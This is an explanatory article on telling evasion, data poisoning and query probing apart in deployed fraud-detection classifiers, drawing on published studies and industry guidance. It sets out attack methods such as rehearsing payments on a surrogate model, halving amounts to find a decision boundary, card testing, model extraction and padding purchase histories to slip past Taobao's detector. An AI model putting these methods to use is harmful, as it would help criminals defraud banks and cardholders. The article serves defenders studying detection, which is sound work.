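# Telling evasion, data poisoning and API probing apart in deployed fraud-detection classifiers

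## How a fraud classifier works in service, and three ways to attack it

A fraud-detection classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. Banks, card networks and merchants run these models on incoming payments and use the estimate to approve a payment, block it or send it to an analyst. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) puts global losses from payment fraud at $9.84 billion in 2011 and $32.39 billion in 2020.

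A criminal can attack the model as well as the customer. Evasion means crafting a fraudulent transaction so that the deployed model scores it as legitimate. Poisoning means getting misleading examples or labels into the data the bank uses to train or retrain the model. Probing means sending requests to the scoring service to learn from its responses how it scores transactions.

A bank may first notice any of these attacks when fraud that the model used to stop starts getting through. It needs to know which attack it faces because the remedies conflict. Retraining on the latest data is a sensible response to evasion, since the new model learns from the fraud that the old one missed. But if an attacker has poisoned that data, retraining brings the damage into the model. Blocking the source of suspicious requests may end API probing, but it does not repair a model that has already learned from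 bad labels.

### One payment, from request to retraining

When a customer uses online banking to send €300 to someone she has never paid before, her request contains a handful of raw fields. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, uses two anonymised bank datasets whose main fields are the amount, the time, a user ID, the recipient's account number and its country, the connection's IP address and network, and a session number.

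Whether a €300 payment looks suspicious depends on the customer's history, so the bank combines the new payment with earlier ones to compute model inputs called aggregated features. Suppose a customer made payments of €40, €65 and €75 in the past seven days and now sends €300 to a new recipient. Her seven-day count is then 4, her seven-day sum is €480 and her seven-day mean is €120, and a further feature marks the recipient as new. Carminati and colleagues' main detectors took more than thirty inputs. Most were counts, sums and means, many of them over windows of one, seven or thirty days.

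Newer systems can use the transaction history directly. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the payments company Ant International that takes a customer's past transactions as a sequence and must produce a score within 120 milliseconds. Both designs need a history, which is often missing. In the test traffic from Ant International's small-merchant business, 77% of payments arrived without one.

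Customers and anyone impersonating them supply only the raw fields, and an attacker cannot choose all of these freely. The recipient has to be an account that the criminals can empty, and the internet address depends on how they got in. In the analysis by Carminati and colleagues, this leaves only the amount and the time under the attacker's full control. The attacker also cannot lower the seven-day sum by undoing the €180 that the customer has already spent. Many combinations of aggregated values match no possible payment, such as a seven-day count of 1 with a seven-day sum above the amount of the payment. The standard attacks from image recognition therefore do not carry over directly, because they adjust each model input separately. An attacker who has read a month of the victim's transactions can still compute the aggregated features and choose the amount and the time to suit them.

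The model turns these inputs into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes the common arrangement, in which the bank approves a payment that scores at or below a lower threshold, blocks one that scores at or above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to an analyst. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, a score of 0.42 would put the €300 payment in the review queue. Hand-written rules often run after the model. In the system described in *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing such rules, they accept, alert or decline based on the score and features such as the amount. Staff can switch these rules on and off at any time, so decisions can change even when the model does not.

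Ant International's decision system instead ranks payments by score and intervenes on a fixed share of traffic, 0.5%, as Han and colleagues report. A wave of suspicious payments would produce more alerts under fixed thresholds, but here the number of alerts depends only on total traffic. The wave shows up only as a higher score at the cut-off, so a team that monitored alert volume alone would miss it.

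After the decision, the bank obtains a feedback label, which marks the payment as fraud or legitimate and is used for retraining. The label comes from a customer report, an analyst's review or a chargeback (the reversal of a card payment after a dispute), and it can arrive anywhere from days to months after the payment. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that a bank employs few investigators, so they check only a small set of alerts. Cardholders rarely read their statements closely, and fraud that nobody reports stays in the data as legitimate. Deng notes that the bank's own decisions also affect which outcomes it can observe. For example, a payment that the bank has blocked will never lead to a chargeback. Prompt, checked labels are therefore most common for payments the model flagged as suspicious and rarest for those it approved with confidence,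 where successful evasions end up.

Some systems learn from the fast and slow labels separately. The card-fraud system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) trains one classifier on investigators' verdicts on recent alerts and another on the labels that arrive later, with a weight between 0 and 1 setting how much each contributes. In such a system, a mistaken verdict on an alert can affect the live score sooner than a mistaken slow label.

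Banks retrain because of drift, a change over time in the inputs, the share of fraud, or the relation between inputs and fraud. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), production systems commonly retrain on a schedule, and the old model keeps scoring until its replacement goes live. Large processors also tend to run a candidate model alongside the live one before promoting it, a practice that *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls standard. At a bank that works this way, a false label recorded today doesn't affect decisions until the next release, possibly weeks later.

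### An invented bank, and what its numbers mean

The following bank is invented, with round figures for easy arithmetic. It handles 1,000,000 transactions a day, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. A "flagged" payment is one the bank either blocks or sends to an analyst.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Legitimate | 4,990 | 993,010 | 998,000 |
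| Total | 6,390 | 993,610 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, the share of fraudulent transactions that the system flags, is 70% (1,400 of 2,000). The false-positive rate, the share of legitimate transactions that it flags, is 0.5% (4,990 of 998,000). Precision, the share of alerts that are real fraud, is about 22% (1,400 of 6,390), so nearly four in five alerts concern honest customers even though the false-positive rate is low. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is useless here because a system that approved every transaction would score 99.8%, higher than the bank's 99.4%.

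Precision depends on how common fraud is, so a published figure may not hold at a bank with a different fraud rate. The best detector in the tests by Carminati and colleagues was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its recall was 96.2% and its precision 70.9% on data with synthetic fraud added. If it flagged the top 1% of payments, as the detectors did in the attack experiments, then about 0.74% of the payments were fraudulent and the false-positive rate was roughly 0.3%. At the invented bank, where fraud makes up 0.2% of traffic, the same detector would have a precision of about 40%.

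The invented bank's alert load is realistic. The bank flags 0.64% of its payments, compared with a limit of 0.5% at Ant International and the 1% that Carminati and colleagues assume a bank can inspect. Its recall of 70% may be optimistic. Han and colleagues report that, on Ant International's wallet business, a model fine-tuned with a tenth of the available labels caught 24.6% of the risk within the 0.5% limit.

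On the day itself, the bank knows only part of the table. It can count its 6,390 alerts at once and estimate precision as soon as analysts have checked a representative sample of them. Since almost all traffic is legitimate, the same sample gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate. Recall, which a successful evasion lowers, takes longest to estimate because the 600 missed frauds remain unidentified among 993,610 unflagged payments until somebody complains.

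### What each attack touches and what it changes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning at which they happen, the attacker's goal, the capabilities the attacker needs and what the attacker knows. Each class has an identifier that begins with NISTAML.

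| Attack | What the attacker touches | What changes | Place in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Raw fields of a payment at decision time | Neither the training data nor the model | Evasion (NISTAML.022); black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) |
| Poisoning | Examples or labels in the training data | The model, from the next retraining on | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013); targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024); backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) |
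| Probing | The response channel | The attacker's knowledge | No class of its own; relies on "query access"; includes model extraction (NISTAML.031) |

Evasion happens at the deployment stage and requires a capability called "testing data control". Testing data here means any input to a trained model, including live payments. An attacker with full knowledge of the model works in a white-box setting. One who can only submit inputs and observe outputs works in a black-box setting, and many attacks fall between the two.

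Poisoning happens during training and requires "training data control". Availability poisoning degrades the whole model, which at the invented bank might push false alarms far above 4,990 a day. Targeted poisoning changes the outcome for only a few chosen cases, so the daily totals could look normal. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into the transactions they want the classifier to pass. It is the only attack in the taxonomy that requires control of both training and testing data, and it would leave a bank with evidence of both poisoning and evasion. Vassilev and colleagues also describe clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker chooses the examples but somebody else labels them. That fits a bank fairly well, because its labels come from customers and analysts.

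Whether fraudsters can poison a payment model is in dispute. Lunghi and colleagues, one of whom works at the payments firm Worldline, doubt it because the training set is generally not available online, and even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter among the many that a production system handles. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues collect, including attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter and a malware-classification service, all depended on models that their operators kept updating with new submissions, and fraud models are updated too. The volume of transactions is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because fraud labels are so rare. Ant International's wallet business had 732 positive examples in its training data, so a few dozen false ones would be a noticeable share.

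NIST has no attack class called probing. It treats query access, the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions, as a capability that several attacks use. These include black-box evasion and model extraction, in which the attacker uses queries to recover information about the model's structure and parameters. Vassilev and colleagues describe extraction as often a step toward other attacks. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has no separate heading for probing either, and sorts attacks on financial AI into seventeen subtypes of poisoning, manipulated inputs, prompt injection and deepfakes. Probing is still worth naming separately for defenders, because a bank may observe the queries well before any attack that uses the answers. Card testing is the mass submission of authorisations to find out which card details are valid, whereas probing is an attempt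 to learn about the model. Older terms can add to the confusion, since Carminati and colleagues use "exploratory" as a synonym for evasion, and Lunghi and colleagues use "inference attacks" for attacks aimed at the contents of the training set.

An attacker can evade a fraud classifier without probing it. With transaction data from another source, the attacker can train a surrogate model to imitate the bank's classifier and test payments on it offline. Carminati and colleagues used such a surrogate, which they call an Oracle, and discarded every candidate payment it classified as fraud, so only the rest reached the bank.

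The three attacks also overlap in practice. Lunghi and colleagues describe a brute-force approach in which a fraudster compromises several cards and makes many transactions with them to learn what the model classifies as genuine, though some of the cards get blocked. Each probe is also a payment, so a fraudulent one that goes through is a successful evasion. Until a customer disputes it, the bank's records may label it as legitimate, and the model could be retrained on that label. It also raises the card's transaction count, which changes the aggregated features for the next probe with that card. An investigator may therefore have to classify the individual acts in a campaign rather than the campaign as a whole.

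### The records a defender has

Six kinds of monitoring data bear on the question, and they become available at different times.

- Request logs record who sent each request, from where and when, and what response went back. They exist immediately.
- Inputs, both the raw fields and the aggregated features computed from them, also exist immediately. If the bank stores only the aggregated features, it loses sight of what the sender actually controlled.
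- Scores are available for every payment, including the ones that raise no alert.
- Alerts show which payments the thresholds and rules picked out. Analysts' verdicts on them follow later, and only for some.
- Labels come last. They are most useful with a date and a source attached, because a chargeback and an analyst's verdict reach the bank by different routes.
- Model versions show which model, rules and thresholds were in force at a given moment, and which data went into each training run.

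A signature is a pattern in these records that is more likely under one attack than under the others or under ordinary change. Four views compete on where to look for one:

1. Probing shows in the request traffic, since nobody can learn much about a model from its responses without sending many related requests.
2. Evasion shows in the transactions themselves, where an attacker with control of a few raw fields has to work around a history that belongs to somebody else.
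3. Poisoning shows in the labels and the retrained model, because it has to alter the data and then the model before it can achieve anything.
4. No signature can be relied on, because a patient attacker can rehearse on a surrogate model, spread requests thinly and imitate ordinary customers.

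## First view: probing shows in the request traffic

An attacker who probes a scoring service has to send it requests, and the bank can look for a pattern in them without waiting to learn which payments were fraudulent. The published attacks also need many requests. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that two standard attacks on an image classifier that returned only a label took an average of 14,720 and 325,200 requests to produce a single misclassified image.

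Any one of those requests might look ordinary. Chen and colleagues point out that malicious inputs have proved difficult to recognise individually, and they argue that a defender who keeps a history of earlier requests has far more information to use. Their argument applies only to attackers who learn by sending requests, not to those who practise on a surrogate model.

### Four kinds of probing

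Attackers send exploratory requests for four main purposes, and each leaves a different pattern.

| Kind | What the attacker wants to know | Pattern in the requests | Innocent traffic that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card testing | Which card details are valid | Many cards, small or similar amounts, many declines | A ticket sale or a donation drive |
| Replay | Whether the same request gets the same response | Identical or nearly identical requests | Automatic retries after a timeout; subscriptions |
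| Boundary search | Where approval turns into refusal | One payment, changed step by step | A customer who tries a smaller amount after a decline |
| Model extraction | How the model responds in general | Inputs spread widely over the possible values | A new business customer with varied payments |

Criminals test cards in two ways, which Visa (2021) calls enumeration and account testing. In enumeration, software guesses combinations of card number, expiry date, security code and postcode until the issuing bank approves one. The attempts concentrate on one or more bank identification numbers (BINs), the leading digits that identify a card's issuer. In account testing, the criminals already have stolen card details and submit one or two small payments per card to find out whether it still works. In both cases they want valid cards to sell or to use at other merchants, so a bank should not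 interpret a wave of card testing as preparation for evasion.

Decline codes help to separate card testing from attempts to learn about the model. Visa advises banks to watch for codes including 14 (invalid account number), 54 (expired card) and N7 (failed security code). These three codes reflect facts about a card, and a run of them suggests card testing. Someone probing the fraud model needs working cards, and would probably get few of these codes and more of code 59 (suspected fraud). Some merchants' banks can't use this clue because they receive only code 05 ("Do Not Honor") in place of the original code.

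Replay is hard to carry out cleanly on a payment system because each completed payment changes the features computed for the next one. If the €300 payment to a new recipient goes through and an attacker sends it again, the seven-day count rises from 4 to 5, the seven-day sum rises from €480 to €780, and the recipient is no longer new. The raw fields are the same apart from the time, but the model receives different inputs, so a different score would not show that the bank had changed the model. A monitor looking for replay should therefore compare raw fields rather than aggregated features.

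In a boundary search, the attacker changes one payment a little at a time to find where the decision flips. The small images that Chen and colleagues used have 3,072 values each, which helps explain why the search took thousands of requests. In a payment, the attacker can vary little beyond the amount and the time. If each response halves the range of possible amounts, about ten responses can locate a boundary between €0 and €1,000 to the nearest euro. A search on a live account might take longer, because every approved payment may move the boundary. Even so, the image experiments are a poor guide to how many requests a bank would see.

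Model extraction needs more requests. In the usual attack, as *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes it, the attacker sends some realistic inputs, trains a first substitute model on the responses, uses that model to generate artificial inputs, and sends those too. With 102,400 requests, an older attack produced a substitute that agreed with a handwritten-digit classifier on 95.1% of test images, and an improved version reached 97.9%. Extracting simple models, such as logistic regression and single decision trees, takes far fewer requests.

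Juuti and colleagues also found that labels alone were enough to train an accurate substitute. A bank therefore cannot rely on returning only "approved" or "declined" to prevent extraction. Withholding the score still helps against evasion, because in their tests evasive inputs built on a substitute worked better against the original model when the attacker had seen the original's probabilities. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which attackers reconstructed financial prediction and risk-assessment models through systematic queries.

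### Counting requests

The simplest request monitor is a velocity counter, which counts the events that share some value, such as a card number, within a set period and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Its usefulness depends largely on which value the bank chooses.

Suppose a small web shop normally receives 40 authorisations an hour, and criminals test 600 stolen cards there in one hour, once each. The counter for each card reads 1, but the shop's counter reads 640, sixteen times the normal figure. If the cards all come from one issuer, the counter for that BIN jumps as well. If somebody instead uses one stolen card for a boundary search, with twelve attempts at twelve different shops, each shop sees only one extra payment, but the card's counter reads 12. The bank's choice of counter therefore determines whether it notices the probing, and the counter that fires gives a first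 indication of the kind of probing.

No single company has the data for all of these counters. A merchant knows the customer's device and internet address, while the issuer sees the card's use at every merchant. Visa advises issuers to monitor spikes in authorisations from the same merchant or BIN, and attempts on sequential or unissued card numbers. For merchants, its *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023) recommends counters by internet address, device and email address. It adds that account-testing payments are often below $10, and that fraudsters sometimes reverse a payment immediately after it is approved.

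Attackers can also switch to requests that the counters do not cover. In 2021 Visa reported that criminals had begun to test cards through authentication requests, which are used to confirm a cardholder's identity. Most earlier campaigns had used only authorisations, so a bank that counted only those would have missed the new tests. Visa's two guides list many things to count but give no false-alarm rates, so each company has to work out how often legitimate traffic on a busy day would set off its counters.

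### Visa's enumeration criteria

Visa also sets limits on the card testing that passes through a merchant in a month. Visa's overview of its Acquirer Monitoring Program, whose name refers to the banks that process payments for merchants, gives two criteria:

- The enumeration ratio is 2,000 basis points (20%) or more. This is the number of enumerated authorisations divided by the number of all authorisations, with approved and declined ones included in both.
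- The number of enumerated authorisations is 300,000 or more.

The overview does not state whether a merchant has to meet both criteria. Two payment companies, Checkout.com (in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program VAMP*) and Solidgate, tell their clients that it does. Solidgate dates the 20% limit from 1 April 2025. Visa's advisory period ended on 30 September 2025. Its overview also lists a stricter merchant limit from 1 April 2026 in several regions, but that change applies to the ratio of fraud and disputes and does not affect the enumeration criteria.

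On this reading, a shop with 9,000 card tests among 10,000 authorisations in a month has an enumeration ratio of 90% but falls far below the required count. A large merchant with 350,000 card tests among 2,000,000 authorisations exceeds the required count, but its ratio of 17.5% is too low. A merchant with 320,000 card tests among 1,200,000 authorisations meets both requirements, with a ratio of 26.7%.

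The criteria are of little use for recognising an attack in progress, because they only count enumerated authorisations that Visa's machine-learning system, Account Attack Intelligence, has already identified. They also apply only to card testing. Even if that system counted every request in one of the 14,720-request searches, the total would be less than a twentieth of 300,000. The criteria give merchants and their banks a reason to stop card testing, but a bank that wants to detect other kinds of probing needs its own monitors.

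### Stripe's payments model

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, has used both counters and learned models against card testing. Stripe reports that it blocked more than 20 million attempts a day at the peak of a wave of attacks between February and August 2022. It added dozens of rate limiters, which cap the number of requests its service will process in a short period, and a model that scores individual transactions for card testing. The rate limiters blocked nearly 40 million card-testing transactions that year, roughly what Stripe blocked in two days at the peak, so other defences evidently stopped most of the attempts.

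In 2025 Stripe announced a more general model, trained on tens of billions of transactions, that it planned to use throughout its payment products. Stripe reported that the model had raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%, "practically overnight". According to the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, the rate rose from 59% to 97%, the same relative improvement, and Stripe supplies the model with recent activity by the buyer, the card, the device and the merchant. With that context, a $2 payment that looks ordinary on its own may look suspicious because the same device has just tried thirty other cards.

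This is the best evidence from a working payment system that related requests reveal card testing. However, it comes from Stripe's descriptions of its own product, and neither account gives a false-positive rate for the new model. The 97% detection rate also depends on what Stripe counts as card testing. Stripe had to devise its own labelling method for its 2022 model because the card networks supply no card-testing labels. If it still uses that method, any attacks the method misses would not lower the detection rate.

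### PRADA: are the distances too regular?

A stateful detector judges each request by comparing it with earlier ones. PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues designed against model extraction, examines the distances between one client's requests. Distances between random points in a bounded space follow something close to a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected honest requests to behave similarly. Software that generates artificial inputs with a fixed step size produces the same few distances over and over. The test runs as follows:

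1. For each new request, PRADA takes the client's earlier requests that received the same decision from the model.
2. It measures the distance from the new request to the nearest of these and adds the result to a list. To save memory, it keeps the request for later comparisons only if that distance is large enough.
3. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
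4. It computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W for the rest and raises an alarm if W falls below a chosen limit, δ.

The statistic is

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in ascending order, x̄ is their mean, and aᵢ are constants derived from the values one would expect in a normal sample of that size. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the distances are far from normal.

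Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a classifier of handwritten digits and a classifier of German traffic signs. For honest traffic, they simulated 30 clients that each sent 6,000 images drawn at random from a dataset. They also ran a separate test of honest traffic with sequences of related images. They divided the honest traffic into blocks of 50 requests and counted any block with at least one alert as a false alarm.

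| Classifier and limit δ | False alarms, by block | Requests before detection | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 120 to 5,560 | None of 3 |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0% | 430 to 5,020 | 1 of 4 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 to 5,020 | 1 of 4 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, without the image sequences | 430 to 5,020 | None of 4 |

The speed of detection depended mainly on when the attacks changed the kind of image they sent. Most switched from real images to artificial ones after 100 requests for the digits or 430 for the traffic signs, and PRADA usually detected them soon afterwards. The attack that took longest to detect sent random images for its first 5,000 requests. PRADA therefore recognises artificial requests rather than extraction itself, and a criminal with a large stock of genuine transactions may have less need to generate artificial ones.

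The image sequences matter most for payments. A self-driving car photographs the same road sign repeatedly as it approaches, so Juuti and colleagues also submitted 207 sequences of 30 such photographs. Images within a sequence were close together and images from different sequences were far apart, so the distribution of distances was far from a bell curve. These harmless sequences set off many false alarms with δ at 0.94, the only one of the three settings that caught all four attacks on the traffic-sign classifier. Juuti and colleagues concluded that it might not be possible to deploy PRADA reliably in every setting. A customer who buys lunch at the same place every day and occasionally books a flight would produce the same mixture of short and long distances.

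### The nearest-neighbour test

Chen and colleagues designed their detector to catch attackers searching for a single evasive input, because that search produces many very similar requests. The detector checks whether a new request has too many close neighbours among the same user's earlier ones.

A neural network called an encoder first converts each image into 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained it on pairs of images to place an image and a slightly rotated or brightened copy close together, and different images far apart. The detector stores the numbers for each user's requests, up to a limit on time or quantity. When a new request arrives, the detector finds the 50 nearest stored requests and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a fixed threshold, the service treats the request as part of an attack and can clear the store and close the account.

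They chose 50 neighbours as a compromise. Using more neighbours lets the defender set a wider limit at the same false-alarm rate, which forces an attacker to space requests further apart, but the gain levels off at around 50. The detector also needs at least that many past requests before it can raise an alarm.

The test data came from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Chen and colleagues set the limit so that 0.1% of the training images would raise an alarm if a user submitted the whole training set in random order. Of the two standard attacks, the one with 14,720 requests set off 288 alarms on average and the one with 325,200 requests set off 6,377. Both rates equal one alarm for every 51 requests, which means the detector fired almost every time it could. The attacks eventually succeeded, but an attacker who lost an account with every alarm would have needed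 hundreds or thousands of accounts. Requests disguised to look less alike set off fewer alarms.

PRADA's false-alarm figures are per block of 50 requests and those of Chen and colleagues are per request, so the two are not comparable. At the invented bank, a rate of 0.1% per request would add about 1,000 false alarms a day to the fraud model's 4,990. That estimate wrongly assumes that the bank's customers' requests resemble a stream of unrelated photographs.

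### Later detectors and a test on text

Two later detectors compare requests differently. SEAT, designed to detect extraction, also uses a trained encoder but counts pairs of unusually similar requests within an account. Blacklight reduces each image to a set of short hashed fingerprints and looks for earlier requests that share many of them. It can search the traffic of all clients together, so it works without knowing which requests come from the same person.

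*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) adapted PRADA and SEAT to text requests sent to large language models and tested them on fourteen pairings of attack and normal traffic, in windows of 1,500 requests. PRADA raised a false alarm on 7.3% of the normal windows and caught 77.8% of the windows that consisted entirely of attack requests. SEAT caught all the attack windows but raised false alarms on 13.6% of the normal ones. The results show that a detector with no false alarms on one kind of data can have many on another, but because both detectors were adapted to a common test procedure, the results do not show that either fails at its original task.

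Liu and colleagues' own method compares a whole window of requests, rather than each request separately, with samples of past normal traffic, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. The statistic adds the average similarity of requests within the window to the average similarity within the normal sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, the result is close to zero. The defender sets the alarm limit by comparing samples of normal traffic with one another, and so needs no examples of attacks.

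The method raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal windows and caught every window that contained only attack requests. It caught 93.7% of windows when attack requests made up a tenth of the window, but only 59.0% when they made up a twentieth. At the invented bank, a window of 1,500 payments would last about two minutes, and a twentieth of it would be 75 attack requests. The method may therefore notice a wave of card testing, but a boundary search on one card would produce far fewer requests than that. A bank's normal traffic also changes with the hour and the season, and a test for any departure from past traffic would react to those changes.

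### Five payments, measured

The published tests of these detectors use images or text, not payment records. A small invented example shows what goes wrong with payments. Two people each make five payments to one merchant. The first has a stolen card and is searching for the highest amount that the model will approve. The second buys coffee, and the model approves every payment. The distance between two payments is the difference in euros. The table gives the distance from each payment to the nearest earlier one and the average distance to the two nearest earlier ones. The second measure is the test of Chen and colleagues, with two neighbours instead of 50.

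| Payment | Search: amount and response | Nearest | Average of two nearest | Coffee: amount | Nearest | Average of two nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €500, declined | – | – | €4.20 | – | – |
| 2 | €250, approved | €250 | – | €4.20 | €0 | – |
| 3 | €375, declined | €125 | €125 | €3.80 | €0.40 | €0.40 |
| 4 | €312, approved | €62 | €62.50 | €4.20 | €0 | €0 |
| 5 | €344, declined | €31 | €31.50 | €12.00 | €7.80 | €7.80 |

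With a limit of €50, the test flags the thief's search at the fifth payment and the honest coffee drinker at the third, fourth and fifth. A lower limit does not help, because the coffee drinker's averages are all smaller than the smallest average in the search. Any limit that flags the thief therefore also flags the coffee drinker, and does so sooner.

The search lowers the amount after a decline and raises it after an approval, halving the distance at each step. An honest customer may well try a smaller amount after a decline, but has little reason to try a larger one as soon as the smaller one goes through. A detector for payments should therefore look at how each request depends on the previous response. PRADA uses responses only to sort requests into groups, and the detector of Chen and colleagues does not use them at all. PRADA's list of distances for the search would be 125, 62 and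 31, which is suspiciously regular, but PRADA does not start testing until the list has more than 100 entries.

### What has to change for payment records

Collecting that many entries would be slow. A card used once a day would take more than three months to reach 100 payments, and almost two months to collect the 50 neighbours the other detector needs. A bank could gather data faster by grouping requests by device, merchant or BIN, but a merchant's traffic combines the habits of thousands of customers, and the attacker's requests would be a small part of it. The bank would also need a shorter test, perhaps one that looks for the alternating pattern in the example, and would have to measure from scratch how often honest customers trigger it.

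Distance is also harder to define for payments. A payment combines an amount, a time, a recipient and a country, so somebody has to decide how much a change of recipient counts relative to a change in the amount. Juuti and colleagues suggest distance measures for images, audio and malware, and Chen and colleagues think that other fields would need their own encoders. Chen and colleagues could train their image encoder on altered copies because a rotated picture of a dog still shows a dog. It is less clear which changes leave a payment essentially the same. A bank might accept a small change in the amount, but not a new recipient.

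A detector needs a baseline for each customer, so that repeat purchases such as rent, subscriptions and the daily coffee count as normal. It could leave out payments to merchants the customer has used for months. The thief's twelve attempts at unfamiliar shops would stand out more clearly. Juuti and colleagues recommend choosing the alarm limit during a period when only honest clients send requests. A bank has no such period, because some fraud is always present, so its baseline will include some attacks.

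The response to an alarm has to change too. Chen and colleagues would close the attacker's account, but the card in a boundary search belongs to the victim, who may be at a till when the bank blocks it. Juuti and colleagues suggest misleading a suspected attacker by returning the second or third most likely answer. That does little harm in an image classifier with ten classes, but a fraud model that only approves or declines would have to approve payments it classifies as fraudulent or decline ones it classifies as legitimate.

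## Second view: evasion shows in the transactions themselves

The detectors in the previous section don't help against a criminal who tests the attack on a surrogate model, because the bank receives no test requests. The bank first sees such an attack when a fraudulent payment arrives. According to the second view, the bank can still recognise the attack from the payment itself.

### Rehearsing on a surrogate model

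Carminati and colleagues tested how well this works by attacking six fraud detectors with payments they had selected offline. Their attacker starts with an old set of bank transactions, a month of the victim's payment history and the ability to make payments from the victim's account. A banking Trojan, malware on the victim's device, could provide both the history and the ability to make payments. The old transactions are harder to get because banks rarely release such data. A month of history often contains few payments; the median was 11 among customers who made more than five a month.

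The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains the surrogate on the old transactions.
2. The attacker chooses an amount to steal and lists possible times for the payment. The customer's counts and sums change only when a payment enters or leaves a time window, so a few moments around each earlier payment cover the possibilities.
3. The attacker combines each candidate payment with the victim's history, computes the aggregated features and scores the result with the surrogate.
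4. The attacker discards every candidate that the surrogate classifies as fraud and submits the rest.

Only the fourth step involves the bank. The rejected candidates never leave the attacker's computer, so the bank's request logs contain no failed attempts or step-by-step search for the boundary. The bank might notice the attacker obtaining the history, for example by logging in from an unfamiliar device, but malware on the victim's own phone can read the same pages without any unusual login.

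The data held about 549,000 payments from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15, all from one banking group. Bank staff had removed the known frauds, so Carminati and colleagues worked with banking experts to create synthetic ones for training the detectors. They then tested three attacks on the detectors, using 20 payments of €2,500, 10 of €10,000 or 5 of €15,000 per victim. The table shows the results for the attacker with the least knowledge, who had only the older dataset and knew nothing about the detector. The evasion rate is the share of submitted payments that the bank failed to flag. A campaign is the whole set of payments from one victim's account.

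| Detector | Recall on ordinary synthetic fraud | Evasion rate | Campaigns detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost (another tree-based model) | 93.6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning (a model that learns from analysts' reviews) | 89.7% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer, the bank's own system | 11.5% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

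Carminati and colleagues summarise their evasion rates as 60% to 100%, although a few results were lower. The lowest was 45%, for the active-learning detector against an attacker who had the bank's training data.

A high evasion rate does not always mean that the crafting worked. Banksealer missed 88.5% of the ordinary synthetic frauds, so it would probably have missed most of the crafted ones however the attacker chose them. The random forest gives much better evidence that crafting worked, because it missed fewer than 4% of ordinary frauds but about 60% of the crafted ones.

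Knowing the bank's training data or how it computed features made little difference to the attacker. With complete knowledge of the detector, the attacker reached an evasion rate of 100% with no campaigns detected, but had to give up many of the planned thefts. Against the random forest, only 31% to 39% of the planned thefts passed the attacker's own filter.

These rates may not hold at a working bank. Both datasets came from the same group, which may have helped the surrogate, and the detectors did not retrain during the attack. Carminati and colleagues acknowledge that banks have more freedom to choose their training data, so the experiment may understate how well real systems perform.

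### Fields that the attacker cannot edit

An attacker's success also depends on which fields they can change. *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2019) examined a detector at the shopping platform Taobao that looked for fake purchases, which dishonest sellers arrange to make their goods seem popular. The buyers could not easily change the price or the suspicion scores Taobao had computed from past records, but they could change their apparent interests. The model measured these by counting the items each buyer had put in a basket or marked as a favourite over the past month in each of about 400 product categories.

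In 66.8% of the fraudulent transactions, the buyer had no recorded interactions, compared with 3.9% of the genuine ones. Taobao's experts attributed these frauds to cheap automated scripts. Although an empty history was about 17 times as common among frauds, only about 36% of the transactions with one would be fraudulent at the test data's ratio of about 30 genuine transactions to each fraudulent one.

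The history was also easy to fill. When Guo and colleagues added 20 well-chosen interactions, 84.9% of the frauds that had started with an empty history got past the detector. Real fraudsters who added activity seem to have added too much, which can itself reveal the evasion. Among buyers with at least one interaction, those in fraudulent transactions averaged 377 a month, compared with 208 for those in genuine ones.

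Taobao's detector had an average precision of 0.892 on unaltered transactions. Average precision summarises precision over all alarm thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector's score fell to 0.238 with 30 added interactions. Guo and colleagues then used adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled crafted frauds to the training data. The retrained model scored 0.89 on unaltered transactions and at least 0.859 under every attack they tried.

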